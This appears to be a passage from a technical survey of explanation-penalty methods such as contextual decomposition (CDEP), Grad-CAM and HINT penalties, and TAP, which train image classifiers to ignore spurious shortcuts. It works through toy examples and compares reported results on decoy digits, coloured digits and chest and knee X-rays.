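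This is why the corner's score of 3.5 is larger than the whole logit. The score also differs from what direct experiments on the network would show. Turning the corner pixel black makes both units inactive and lowers the logit from 2 to 0. Turning the stroke black instead gives a logit of 3. Singh and colleagues compared contextual decomposition with both kinds of experiment on a large image network and found that the results were similar in early layers but diverged in later ones.

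Some of the gap comes from the bias. Without the stroke, contextual decomposition would assign the whole bias to the corner, and the corner's β in the first unit would be 1 instead of 1.5. The corner's score therefore depends on the rest of the picture. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* addresses this problem for text by averaging a phrase's importance over many contexts generated by a language model.

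### Where the score and the gradient disagree

Contextual decomposition catches the failure that defeats RRR. Take the coloured patch again, with *x* = 1 when it is present and 0 when it isn't, and a network that computes

$$
f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-2)
$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 when the patch appears, but the slope is zero both with and without the patch, so RRR adds no penalty. For a photograph with the patch, β is 2 in the first unit and 1 in the second, so the patch's score is 2 − 1 = 1, which equals the full change in output.

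The silent unit in the worked example is a similar case. A small change to the corner leaves that unit at zero, so no gradient flows through it. On a picture with a fainter stroke (*s* = 0.25), the corner would make the unit output 1. The decomposition detects this dependence before it affects an answer.

Conversely, CDEP can fail to penalise a shortcut that a network uses to suppress units. Suppose a marked square contributes −2 to a unit and the rest of the picture contributes 5. The unit outputs 3, but would output 5 without the square. The ReLU rule turns β = −2 into 0 and assigns all 3 to γ, so the square's score is zero even though it lowers the output. The gradient is −2, so RRR would penalise it.

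The original rule for LSTMs did not have this blind spot. Murdoch and colleagues averaged over the order in which the two parts arrive. For an activation function *a* and two parts, their rule is

$$
\beta_i=\tfrac12\Big(\big[a(\beta_{i-1})-a(0)\big]+\big[a(\beta_{i-1}+\gamma_{i-1})-a(\gamma_{i-1})\big]\Big)
$$

With a ReLU, this gives −1 for the suppressing square, and 1 instead of 2 for the silent unit. Godin, Demuynck and colleagues extended this approach to convolutional networks in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* (2018), and kept the bias separate from the group's share. Singh and colleagues started from a similar version but abandoned it because, on deep image networks, it gave very large scores to regions that should not have mattered. Their new ReLU rule stopped this, and dividing the bias made the heat maps less noisy. They judged both changes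 by looking at heat maps. The changes made little difference on their smaller networks for digits and film reviews.

The sum of β and γ is exact, but the way it is split between them is a convention. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) calls the decomposition an approximation that cannot give the exact impact of a particular word. There is some evidence that the approximation is good. In *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) trained small networks on 500 simulated data sets in which a single frequency of the input signal determined the label, then checked how often each explanation method ranked that frequency first. Contextual decomposition failed to do so 0.4% of the time, against 4.2% for integrated gradients. Those networks were trained without a penalty, so the test does not show whether the scores stay accurate when they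 are penalised during training.

### The CDEP loss

For each training picture *x_i*, the user supplies one or more groups of pixels *S* and a target score for each. Rieger and colleagues then minimise

$$
\sum_i\sum_c -y_{ic}\log f_\theta(x_i)_c\;+\;\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S})-\mathrm{expl}_{x_{i,S}}\big\rVert_1
$$

The first term is the usual classification loss over classes *c*. The second is the L1 distance between the group's scores and their targets, which is the sum of the absolute differences. When the group is a shortcut, such as the coloured patch in the lesion photographs, the target is usually zero.

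Their text describes one more step, which the formula omits. Before comparing the scores with the targets, they apply a softmax to the decomposition to turn it into probabilities. They define the decomposition as the pair (β, γ), so the natural reading is that each class gets the value

$$
\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{\gamma}}
$$

A softmax across the classes would make no sense with a target of zero, because its values always add up to 1. In the worked example, the corner's value is 0.993 for "7", where β = 3.5 and γ = −1.5, and 0.5 for "3", where both are 0.

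After this step, a group that contributes nothing (β = 0) has a value of 0.5 if γ is 0 and 0.12 if γ is 2, so a target of zero no longer corresponds to zero contribution. The value approaches zero only when γ is far above β, so training can lower the penalty by raising γ as well as by lowering β. Suppose the network learned to add 10 to the logits of both classes, using only the stroke. The predicted probabilities would stay the same, but the corner's value for "7" would fall from 0.993 to 0.007.

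The later version of the loss given by Singh, Ha and Yu has no softmax and compares β with its target directly, which prevents that problem. But the penalty can still vanish while the logit depends on the corner. Suppose the second unit's weight in the logit for "7" changes from 1 to −0.75. The corner's β becomes 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the penalty is also 0. The logit stays at 2 because the second unit is inactive, and it still drops to 0 when the corner goes black. On other pictures the second unit would fire, and the classification loss would then counteract the change. These hand-made cases don't show that trained networks behave this way, but they suggest one reason for caution about CDEP's gains, which Friedrich and colleagues also found when the masks were arbitrary.

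### Scores for groups and their interactions

A gradient penalty adds up one number per pixel. Contextual decomposition can score any group as a unit, and a group's score need not equal the sum of its members' scores. Singh, Ha and Yu define the interaction between two groups as the difference:

$$
\beta(A\cup B)-\beta(A)-\beta(B)
$$

Their example is the phrase "not very good". An LSTM can treat "very good" as strongly positive and "not" as reversing it, but scores for single words would not show the reversal.

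Two networks, each with two input pixels, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, show what this makes possible. One adds the pixels. The other outputs the smaller of the two, so its output is high only when both are bright.

| Network | β of *a* alone | β of *b* alone | β of both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(*b*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(*a* − *b*) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the user sets a target score of zero for each pixel on its own and compares β with the target directly, the penalty is positive for the first network and zero for the second. A gradient penalty on both pixels would penalise both networks, because each network's output has a slope of 1 with respect to *a*. A gradient penalty cannot penalise the pixels' separate effects without also penalising their joint effect.

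The target can also be nonzero. Rieger and colleagues trained a small network on COMPAS, a data set about whether defendants reoffended within two years, and pushed up the importance of race and its interactions so that the network would learn how the other features relate to race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly recommended for prison fell from 47% to 39% for Black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Accuracy hardly changed. Hiding race from the network instead gave 44% and 23%. These figures average only five runs, and the rates for Black defendants varied by two to four points between runs.

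A group can also be a single word. In film reviews, Rieger and colleagues inserted "text" at a random place in every positive training sentence and "video" in every negative one, then set the target score for those words to zero. This raised test accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4%. When the shortcut was instead "he" and "she", which indicated the label in about 2% of the training sentences, accuracy on test sentences with those pronouns rose from 64.2% to 78.0%. Both results fall short of the 86.2% that Singh and colleagues had reached on ordinary reviews with code from the same public source. The experiment includes no other explanation penalty, so it doesn't show whether RRR would have done as well.

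### From colour to shape

Region masks fail when the shortcut occupies the same pixels as the evidence, as in ColorMNIST. Each digit class has its own colour in the training images, and the colours are inverted in the test images. Masking the coloured pixels would also mask the digit.

Rieger and colleagues get round this by penalising pixels one at a time. A single pixel of a red 7 shows that the digit is red but gives almost no information about its shape, which depends on the arrangement of many pixels. If no pixel may contribute on its own, the network has to rely on combinations. Penalising every pixel in every image would take too much computation, so for each training batch they sample positions, favouring those where digits usually have ink, and set the target score for each to zero.

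The method works only in part. Accuracy on the inverted colours rose from almost nothing to 31%, while RRR and expected gradients did no better than guessing. Stronger penalties gave higher accuracy, which suggests that the term was acting on colour. But penalising single-pixel scores can't fully prevent the network from using colour. If *a* and *b* in the table above are the red values of two neighbouring pixels, the second network detects colour only when both pixels are red, and each pixel scores zero on its own. Larger groups of pixels also contain more of the shape, so penalising them would start to suppress evidence the network should use.

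### One forward pass and one backward pass

Rieger and colleagues also argue for CDEP on computational grounds. They point out that RRR's double backpropagation requires every component of the network to be twice differentiable. It also requires storing the activations and gradients of all layers, which they say more than doubles the memory needed.

β and γ, by contrast, come out of the forward pass. They are ordinary functions of the weights, built from multiplications, additions and ReLUs, so the penalty needs only first derivatives and standard backpropagation can handle it together with the classification loss. Rieger and colleagues conclude that one forward and one backward pass per batch are enough, with a small and constant amount of extra memory.

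Each pass also takes more computation, because every linear layer has to multiply its weights by β and by γ separately. Singh and colleagues estimate that a decomposition takes about as much computation as a forward pass through the network. Each additional group needs its own decomposition, so penalising one mask per lesion photograph takes much less computation than penalising many single pixels. The colour experiment relied on sampling for this reason.

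Freezing the early layers of a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs and retraining only the last few, as people often do, saves more computation. The values of β and γ that leave the frozen layers never change for a given picture and mask, so a program can calculate them once, store them, and train the last layers on the stored pairs. With a gradient penalty, the gradient with respect to the pixels still has to be propagated back through the frozen layers at every step. For the lesion photographs, Rieger and colleagues froze the early layers of VGG16, a standard image network, and trained only its fully connected layers. *Re CDEP*, a reimplementation that grew out of a 2021 reproducibility challenge, also calculates the decomposition through the main body of VGG16 before training.

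However, the frozen layers respond to the coloured patch as strongly as before, and training can change only how the last layers use that response. If a frozen layer has mixed the patch and the lesion into the same units, the last layers cannot separate them.

CDEP also needs a rule for each kind of layer. Rieger and colleagues present it as a method for arbitrary architectures, but they note in their public code, *deep explanation penalization*, that the decomposition does not work for all types of network and that users may have to write their own function to go through the layers. RRR needs no such rules, because standard software already calculates gradients for any differentiable network.

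## Penalising or rewarding activation maps

RRR and CDEP score the pixels of the picture, whereas the methods in this family score positions inside the network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers, called activations, that record how strongly the filter responded at each position. The grid keeps the layout of the picture, so a mask over the picture's top-right corner also marks the top-right corner of the grid.

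### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed a heat map that shows which regions support a chosen class. They took it from the last convolutional layer, because its filters respond to whole parts of objects, while the fully connected layers after it lose track of position. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel *k* at position (*i*, *j*), *Z* the number of positions, and $y^c$ the logit for class *c*. Then

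$$
\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad
L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c\,A^k_{ij}\Big)
$$

The weight α is the average gradient of the logit with respect to one channel. The map *L* is the sum of the channels weighted by α, with negative values set to zero to show only evidence in favour of the class.

Suppose a layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, and the grey square is in the top-right corner of the picture. Channel 1 responds only to the square and channel 2 responds to the digit. The logit is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its slope.

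| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, activation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | |
| Channel 1, slope | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Channel 2, activation | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Channel 2, slope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM map | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| True contribution to the logit | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | |

The square supplies 8 of the 12 points in the logit but only 2 of the 6 points in the map, because averaging the slopes has spread the steep slope in the corner over all four positions. Averaging the slopes loses nothing in networks that, like ResNet-18, average each channel over the whole grid before the final layer, because the slope is then the same at every position.

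The ReLU also hides shortcuts that lower the class's logit, so a penalty on the map would miss them. If the corner's slope were −2, the square would lower the logit by 8, but the ReLU would change its value in the map from −2 to 0.

### Stretching and normalising the map

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the activation map from VGG-16 has only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 256 pixels. To compare the map with a mask, people usually stretch it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells. If two neighbouring cells have the values 4 on the digit and 0 on the corner, stretching each to a width of four pixels gives the row 4, 4, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0. If the mask marks the last four pixels, the squared penalty is 2.5, although the corner's own cell is zero. Training can remove that penalty only by lowering the value on the digit.

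A cell's position also only roughly indicates where its evidence came from. Assuming the usual 2 by 2 pooling, each cell in the last convolutional layer of the small network that Friedrich and colleagues used for digits depends on a window of 14 by 14 pixels, a quarter of the picture. One of their published Grad-CAM maps for an unpenalised network doesn't highlight the grey square, even though the network's accuracy shows that it relied on the squares.

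Their version of the Grad-CAM penalty normalises the map before applying the mask:

$$
\lambda\sum_n\big\lVert M_n\odot \mathrm{norm}\big(\text{Grad-CAM}(x_n)\big)\big\rVert^2
$$

They don't define the normalisation in this formula, but dividing by the largest value is a common choice. In the example above, with only the corner marked, the raw penalty is 2² = 4 and the normalised one is 1. If training halves every value in the map, the raw penalty drops to 1 and the normalised one doesn't change. Normalising therefore stops the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking all its scores together. But it also lets the network lower the penalty by raising values elsewhere in the map. If the bottom-left value rises from 2 to 8, the corner's normalised value falls to 0.25 and its penalty to 0.06, although the square still contributes as much to the logit.

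### The original Grad-CAM penalty

The published source of the Grad-CAM penalty contains a different formula. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, wanted to stop a network from diagnosing diseased sugar beet leaves by the nutrient gel under them. Their penalty is that of RRR, moved from the pixels to the output *h* of the last convolutional layer:

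$$
\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\Big(M_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k c_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2
$$

Here $c_k$ is a weight that compensates for unequal class sizes, and the mask covers everything except the leaf. The formula contains gradients but no activations, no averaging over positions and no ReLU. It therefore keeps the corner's steep slope, which Grad-CAM averages with the slopes at other positions, and counts both negative and positive slopes. Schramowski and colleagues used Grad-CAM itself to inspect the trained networks.

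A penalty that leaves out the activations can shrink without any change in what the network computes. If we multiply every filter in the last convolutional layer of a ReLU network by 100 and divide every weight that reads its output by 100, the network computes the same function. The slopes become 100 times smaller, and the penalty, which squares them, becomes 10,000 times smaller. Grad-CAM multiplies slopes by activations, so this change doesn't affect it. The penalty itself doesn't discourage such lopsided weights, but weight decay does.

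Results reported for "RRR-G" or "the Grad-CAM penalty" can refer to either formula, so they are not always comparable.

### HINT as a ranking

HINT was first developed for networks that answer questions about pictures. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) used a network that receives a picture as a set of boxes around objects, each described by a list of numbers. They scored each box using records of where people looked when answering the same questions. The score is the average human attention inside the box divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside it. A box with an average of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside scores 0.75.

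The network's own importance score for box *r* is the slope of the correct answer's score $o$ with respect to the numbers $P^r_i$ that describe the box, added up:

$$
\alpha^r=\sum_i\frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i},\qquad
\mathcal L=\sum_{(r',\,r)\in S}\big|\alpha^{r'}-\alpha^{r}\big|+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{task}}
$$

*S* contains every pair of boxes that the network and people rank in opposite orders. The loss uses only the order because human scores lie between 0 and 1, while slopes are unbounded. Unlike in the penalty methods, λ here multiplies the ordinary task loss, and Selvaraju and colleagues set it to 10.

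Suppose people rank a skateboard above a boy and the boy above a tree, but the network scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The skateboard wrongly scores below the other two, so the loss is the sum of the two gaps, 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the scores become 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, the loss is zero, although the tree matters almost as much to the network as the skateboard.

They chose slopes after a simpler method, training the network's attention weights to match people's, made no difference to accuracy on a test with shifted answers. These weights set how much each box counts, but later layers could still ignore the boxes. Hiding boxes one at a time changed the answer's score, and this change had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights, against 0.48 with the slopes.

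HINT brought the network's ranking of image regions only slightly closer to people's. On test pictures, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.007 to 0.06 for question answering and from 0.008 to 0.17 for captions. HINT also improved answer accuracy, but Shrestha and colleagues later matched that gain with meaningless annotations.

### HINT as a squared error

Friedrich and colleagues replaced the ranking with a comparison between a normalised Grad-CAM map and a mask that is 1 on the relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere:

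$$
\frac1N\sum_n\big\lVert \mathrm{norm}\big(\text{Grad-CAM}(x_n)\big)-M_n\big\rVert^2
$$

This is a different method, which sets an absolute target for every pixel and uses no boxes or pairs. The target outside the digit is zero, so the formula also penalises importance on the grey square, even though Friedrich and colleagues describe HINT as a pure reward.

The penalty is weak, however, because the square is small. Suppose the digit covers 100 pixels and the square 16. A map that gives full importance to both has an error of 16. A map that gives the square no importance and the digit half importance has an error of 25, so the loss is lower for the map that highlights the shortcut.

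### Why a reward leaves the shortcut in place

Even a perfect reward for the digit doesn't remove the square's influence. Suppose a clear shape and a square of a given shade each add 3 points to the score of the digit they indicate. A reward might raise the shape's effect to 6 points and leave the square's at 3. A clear 7 with the square shade for 3 then gets 6 points for "7" and 3 for "3", and the network answers correctly. If the 7 is so smudged that its shape adds only a third as much, "7" gets 2 points and the network answers "3".

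A reward can therefore raise accuracy on a decorrelated test set by outweighing the shortcut, while the model still misclassifies the hardest images. With a penalty that reduced the square's effect to zero, the model would also classify the smudged 7 correctly.

Schramowski and colleagues see another reason to prefer a penalty for the sugar beet leaves. A newly infected leaf may show no visible symptoms, so even plant scientists can't always identify the evidence a model should use.

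### TAP: penalising the activations themselves

Zhang and colleagues removed gradients from the penalty altogether. TAP adds up the activations of all channels at each position of layer *l* and penalises the total wherever the mask applies:

$$
A^l=\sum_c\sigma(Z^l_c),\qquad
\mathcal L_{\mathrm{TAP}}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\lVert \mathcal D(M,l)\odot A^l\big\rVert_1
$$

$Z^l_c$ is the output of channel *c* before the ReLU σ, and *L* is the number of penalised layers. The function 𝒟 shrinks the mask to the size of the layer by widening the marked region by one pixel in every direction, then averaging over blocks. For example, a 4 by 4 square in the corner of a 28 by 28 digit widens to 5 by 5, since it can grow only inwards. On a 14 by 14 layer, each cell covers 2 by 2 pixels, so the four cells in the corner get a mask value of 1, the four cells bordering them get 0.5, and the one diagonally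 next to them gets 0.25.

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the L1 norm is their weighted sum. Computing it requires only the forward pass, which makes training with TAP almost as fast as ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues penalise only the outputs of the four main blocks in ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 and of the pooling layers in VGG-16.

Their theorem connects small activations to the input gradients that RRR penalises. Since no gradient passes through a ReLU that outputs zero, the layer's output has zero slope with respect to a pixel if every unit whose window includes that pixel is off. For filters of width $\kappa^1,\dots,\kappa^l$, the units at position (*a*, *b*) that matter for pixel (*i*, *j*) satisfy

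$$
i-\kappa^1-\dots-\kappa^l+l\;\le\;a\;\le\;i
$$

and likewise for *b* and *j*. With two layers of 3 by 3 filters, that is a block of 5 by 5 units. The proof shows that wherever the activations of these units are at a minimum with respect to the filters, and the layer below is active, the units must be off.

The theorem supports the method less than it may seem to, because it describes minimising the activations alone, whereas in training the classification loss works against the penalty. The block of relevant units also grows with depth, to 21 by 21 after ten layers of 3 by 3 filters, but TAP widens the mask by only one pixel, so units outside the mask can still respond to the shortcut. In practice, TAP did reduce the gradients, with less than 1% of the strongest quarter of input gradients falling on the shortcut.

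Turning units off can also avoid the locality problem of input gradients. If all the units that respond to the grey squares output zero for all ten shades, the later layers receive the same zeros every time, so the shade can't affect the answer. This works because every training picture has a square. In the lesion photographs, only benign cases have a coloured patch, so the network could learn to treat a region of zeros where the patch lies as a sign that the lesion is benign.

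A network can also reduce the TAP penalty by rescaling, in the opposite direction from the rescaling that reduces the original Grad-CAM penalty. Making the activations 100 times smaller and the weights applied to them 100 times larger leaves the output unchanged but makes the penalty much smaller.

### Digits and X-rays with added shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues compared TAP with RRR and RBR, which they took to be the strongest existing penalties, and averaged every result over five runs. They first trained a two-layer network on decoy digits. When the shades were shuffled, the network was right 81.9% of the time without a penalty, 98.7% with RRR, 98.2% with RBR and 97.9% with TAP. A network trained on digits without squares also scored 98.7%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TAP trails slightly because much of a shallow network is in its fully connected layer, which TAP doesn't penalise.

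The unpenalised network did even worse on digits with no squares (62.7%), possibly because an empty black corner resembles the nearly black square of a 9.

The X-ray experiments used deeper networks. One data set has 5,232 chest X-rays of children, about two thirds of them with pneumonia. The other has 8,260 knee X-rays, sorted into five grades of osteoarthritis. Zhang and colleagues added a short text tag to a corner of each X-ray, such as "ABC" for healthy lungs and "XYZ" for pneumonia, to imitate the labels that hospitals put on X-rays.

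The chest results are F-scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms; higher is better. Each cell gives the score with matching tags, then with swapped tags.

| Training, chest X-rays | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On pictures without tags | 0.916 / 0.913 | 0.925 / 0.919 | 0.942 / 0.943 |
| Unpenalised | 0.986 / 0.717 | 0.974 / 0.711 | 0.994 / 0.426 |
| RRR | 0.936 / 0.928 | 0.922 / 0.891 | 0.994 / 0.429 |
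| RBR | 0.974 / 0.825 | 0.927 / 0.923 | 0.952 / 0.922 |
| TAP | 0.930 / 0.922 | 0.926 / 0.923 | 0.941 / 0.945 |

TAP is the only method that works on all three networks, although RRR does slightly better on VGG-16 and RBR equals TAP on ResNet-18. RRR failed on DenseNet-121 because its penalty was in effect switched off. The best λ found was 10⁻⁷ there, compared with 10⁻³ for the other two networks, and the scores are almost identical to those of the unpenalised network.

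For the knees, the measure is how many grades off the network is on average, so lower is better. Each cell again gives the result with matching tags first, then with shuffled tags.

| Training, knee X-rays | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On pictures without tags | 0.490 / 0.490 | 0.596 / 0.602 | 0.610 / 0.600 |
| Unpenalised | 0.000 / 1.587 | 0.002 / 1.641 | 0.000 / 1.650 |
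| RRR | 0.275 / 1.167 | 0.819 / 1.224 | 1.179 / 1.233 |
| RBR | 0.410 / 1.422 | 0.258 / 1.304 | 0.763 / 1.322 |
| TAP | 0.399 / 0.587 | 0.595 / 0.607 | 0.597 / 0.623 |

Here TAP clearly does best on every network. On VGG-16 it still leaves a gap of almost 0.2 between matching and shuffled tags, so that network still uses the tag to some extent. RRR's errors with shuffled tags are close to 1.25. Some other runs had that error with no variation at all, as would happen if a network gave every knee the same grade. RRR seems to have kept DenseNet-121 from learning much, since its score was poor even with matching tags.

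Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiments with a vertical stripe near the picture's edge, whose brightness revealed the label. When the stripes were shuffled, TAP scored best in five of the six cases. The exception was VGG-16 on chest X-rays, where RRR scored 0.927 and TAP 0.907. TAP did not always match a network trained on clean pictures. On knees, its error was 0.845 for DenseNet-121, against 0.623 for clean training, and 0.687 for VGG-16, against 0.505. On another network, EfficientNet-B0, TAP removed the reliance on the knee tags, RBR reduced it and RRR failed.

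Every method benefits from exact masks and from the way Zhang and colleagues chose λ. They tested on validation pictures with shuffled tags, which they could make only because they had added the tags themselves. The comparison leaves out CDEP and both forms of the Grad-CAM penalty.

### Shortcuts that re-emerge in deep layers

The knee results raise the question of why RRR can flatten the gradient at the tag and still leave the network dependent on the tag. With RRR on VGG-16, only 2% of the tag's area lay in the strongest quarter of input gradients, down from 66% without a penalty. Yet shuffling the tags raised the error from 0.275 to 1.167.

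The activations show where the information went. The next table gives the percentage of the tag's area that lies in the strongest quarter of activations in the deepest layer Zhang and colleagues examined. If the tag had no special influence on the activations, this percentage would be about 25%.

| Training | Chest, VGG-16 | Chest, ResNet-18 | Chest, DenseNet-121 | Knee, VGG-16 | Knee, ResNet-18 | Knee, DenseNet-121 |
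|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On pictures without tags | 6 | 6 | 20 | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Unpenalised | 84 | 74 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RRR | 5 | 41 | 89 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| RBR | 86 | 19 | 33 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| TAP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Under RRR and RBR, the tag often dominates the last layer even when the input gradients look clean. Zhang and colleagues call this re-emergence. The rate at which the tag dominates fits the accuracy results. For RRR on VGG-16, it is low for chests, where the method worked, and 100% for knees, where it failed.

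TAP's low figures are partly guaranteed, because it trains the network to lower these activations. The networks trained without tags are a better reference. They reach 2% to 20% with no such training, which suggests that a network that doesn't rely on the tag largely stops responding to it by the last layer. In the earlier layers, the same networks respond strongly to the tags (60% to 100%), presumably because printed letters have sharp edges. Strong early activations therefore don't show that a network relies on the tag. For example, TAP's DenseNet-121 for knees had 99% in the third block and 0% in the fourth, and the tags had almost no effect on its predictions.

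### Masks from a teacher network

Zhang and colleagues also tried masks made by a second network, the teacher. They trained it on 10% or 1% of the training pictures, which they held back and left untagged. For each tagged picture, the mask marked every pixel where the teacher's input gradient, scaled to run from 0 to 1, was below a threshold τ. Because the teacher was trained without tags, it should give them little importance, so they should fall inside the mask.

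The table shows results with wrong or random tags at τ = 0.01. The chest columns are F-scores (higher is better) and the knee columns are errors (lower is better).

| Masks and method | Chest, VGG-16 | Chest, ResNet-18 | Chest, DenseNet-121 | Knee, VGG-16 | Knee, ResNet-18 | Knee, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact masks, TAP | 0.922 | 0.923 | 0.945 | 0.587 | 0.607 | 0.623 |
| 10% teacher, TAP | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.934 | 0.889 | 1.009 | 0.758 |
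| 1% teacher, TAP | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.890 | 1.153 | 0.776 |
| Random masks, TAP | 0.875 | 0.666 | 0.302 | 1.212 | 1.148 | 1.590 |
| 10% teacher, RRR | 0.496 | 0.805 | 0.348 | 1.375 | 1.238 | 1.232 |
| 10% teacher, RBR | 0.719 | 0.793 | 0.815 | 1.203 | 1.512 | 1.568 |

On chests, the teacher's masks were almost as good as exact ones, even when the teacher was trained on only 1% of the pictures. That teacher scored 0.668, and its students scored far higher. A poor classifier can evidently still identify the parts of a picture that don't matter. On knees, teacher masks worked reasonably well only for DenseNet-121. The VGG-16 student had an error of 0.198 with matching tags and 0.889 with shuffled ones, so it still relied on the tags.

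Raising τ marks more of the tags but also more of the lungs and bones, and results mostly got worse. Mask quality hardly mattered on the decoy digits, where TAP scored 96.6% with the 10% teacher's masks and 96.1% with random ones.

Attention transfer copies the teacher more directly, by training the student to reproduce the teacher's activation maps. It came close to TAP on two of the three chest networks. On knees with ResNet-18, it had a lower error than TAP (0.882 against 1.009) but relied more on the tags.

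### Penalties on activations since 2025

Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, replaced hand-drawn masks with maps from WeCLIP+, a vision-language model that locates things named in a text prompt. They compute a class activation map *S*, the simpler ancestor of Grad-CAM, scale it and the reference map *M* so that each adds up to 1, and minimise

$$
\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,M)=\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\log\frac{S_{ij}}{M_{ij}}
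$$

This quantity becomes very large wherever the network gives importance to a region that is almost empty in the reference map. The loss therefore penalises reliance on the wrong region much more strongly than HINT's ranking does. Training uses only this loss for the first 11 to 13 rounds, then adds the classification loss.

On ColorMNIST with the colours inverted, the method reached 64.9%, compared with 31.0% for CDEP and 0.1% for RRR. On decoy digits it reached 96.2%, slightly below CDEP at 97.2% and RRR at 99.0%. The figures for CDEP and RRR match those Rieger and colleagues published in 2020, so Yang and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the older methods again.

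For ColorMNIST, they also reduced each reference map to a thin band along the digit's outline, which pushes the network to rely on shape. For the decoy digits, their list of background prompts included "corner patch". The method removes the need to draw masks, but someone still has to know what the shortcut is.

Another approach leaves the explanation out of the loss. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) trains a mask on boxes drawn by people and multiplies the feature maps by it before classification. Accuracy stayed at about 75%, and a standard measure of how well the heat maps locate the object rose from 0.584 to 0.715. Confident predictions with most of their evidence outside the box fell from 1.24% of test pictures to 0.06%. Training the mask on boxes shuffled between pictures still produced 27% of the gain in localisation, so part of the improvement doesn't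 depend on correct annotations.

RR-ClArC penalises a network's sensitivity to a direction in its activations that represents the shortcut, such as "has a coloured patch", so the shortcut's region in the image doesn't need to be marked. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that RR-ClArC usually came second among the correction methods compared, behind CFKD. The penalty depends on finding the right direction, and some runs needed more than 200 passes through the data.

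The TAP paper leaves non-convolutional networks to future work. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let attention heads exchange information between them, may be a harder case. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that heads in three such networks attended to annotation marks on chest X-rays. Disabling all three heads identified as responsible produced no statistically detectable change in the output (*p* = 0.53), apparently because information about the marks had spread through the rest of the network. A penalty on a few chosen heads could miss such a shortcut.

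## Results on decoy digits and clothing images

Most direct comparisons of these methods use small pictures with an artificial shortcut. Researchers who add the shortcut know exactly which pixels to mask, and they can scramble it in the test pictures. The three recurring data sets are digits with grey squares, clothing with grey squares, and coloured digits.

### The three data sets

Ross and colleagues introduced DecoyMNIST, a set of digit images with a 4 by 4 grey square in a random corner of each. The square's shade encodes the digit in the training images and is random in the test images. The set has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the square takes up about 2% of each image. Rieger and colleagues consider this a fairly simple task for a penalty, because the square is always in a corner and isn't entangled with the features that identify the digit.

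DecoyFMNIST puts the same squares on FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. Friedrich and colleagues added it because MNIST is overused and too easy. The same small network, trained and tested without squares, scores 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothing. Clothing is harder to classify but the shortcut is just as easy, so the squares lower an unpenalised network's accuracy by 31 points on clothing, compared with 20 on digits.

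In ColorMNIST the shortcut is the colour of the digit itself, which is inverted in the test set. A network that sorts digits purely by colour therefore gets almost every test image wrong and scores close to 0%, while one that guesses at random among the ten digits scores 10%. Only a score above 10% indicates that the network has learned something about shape.

### The first results, from 2017 and 2020

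Ross and colleagues tested RRR on DecoyMNIST with a network of two hidden layers (50 and 30 units) and a penalty weight of 1,000. With masks on all the squares, test accuracy rose from 55% to about 96%, the same network's level on ordinary digits. They compared RRR only with the unpenalised network. They suggest the unpenalised network beat guessing even when the squares misled it because the rule for reading shades isn't very simple and the one for recognising digits isn't very complex, so it learned some of both.

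Rieger and colleagues compared three penalties in 2020, averaging each score over thirty runs.

| Test accuracy, % | Unpenalised | CDEP | RRR | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | 60.1 ± 5.1 | 97.2 ± 0.8 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 97.8 ± 0.2 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 31.0 ± 2.3 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 10.0 ± 0.1 |

The paper describes the three penalties as roughly equal on the squares. That is fair in practice, but RRR's 1.8-point lead over CDEP is too large to be chance, given thirty runs whose scores vary by about a point.

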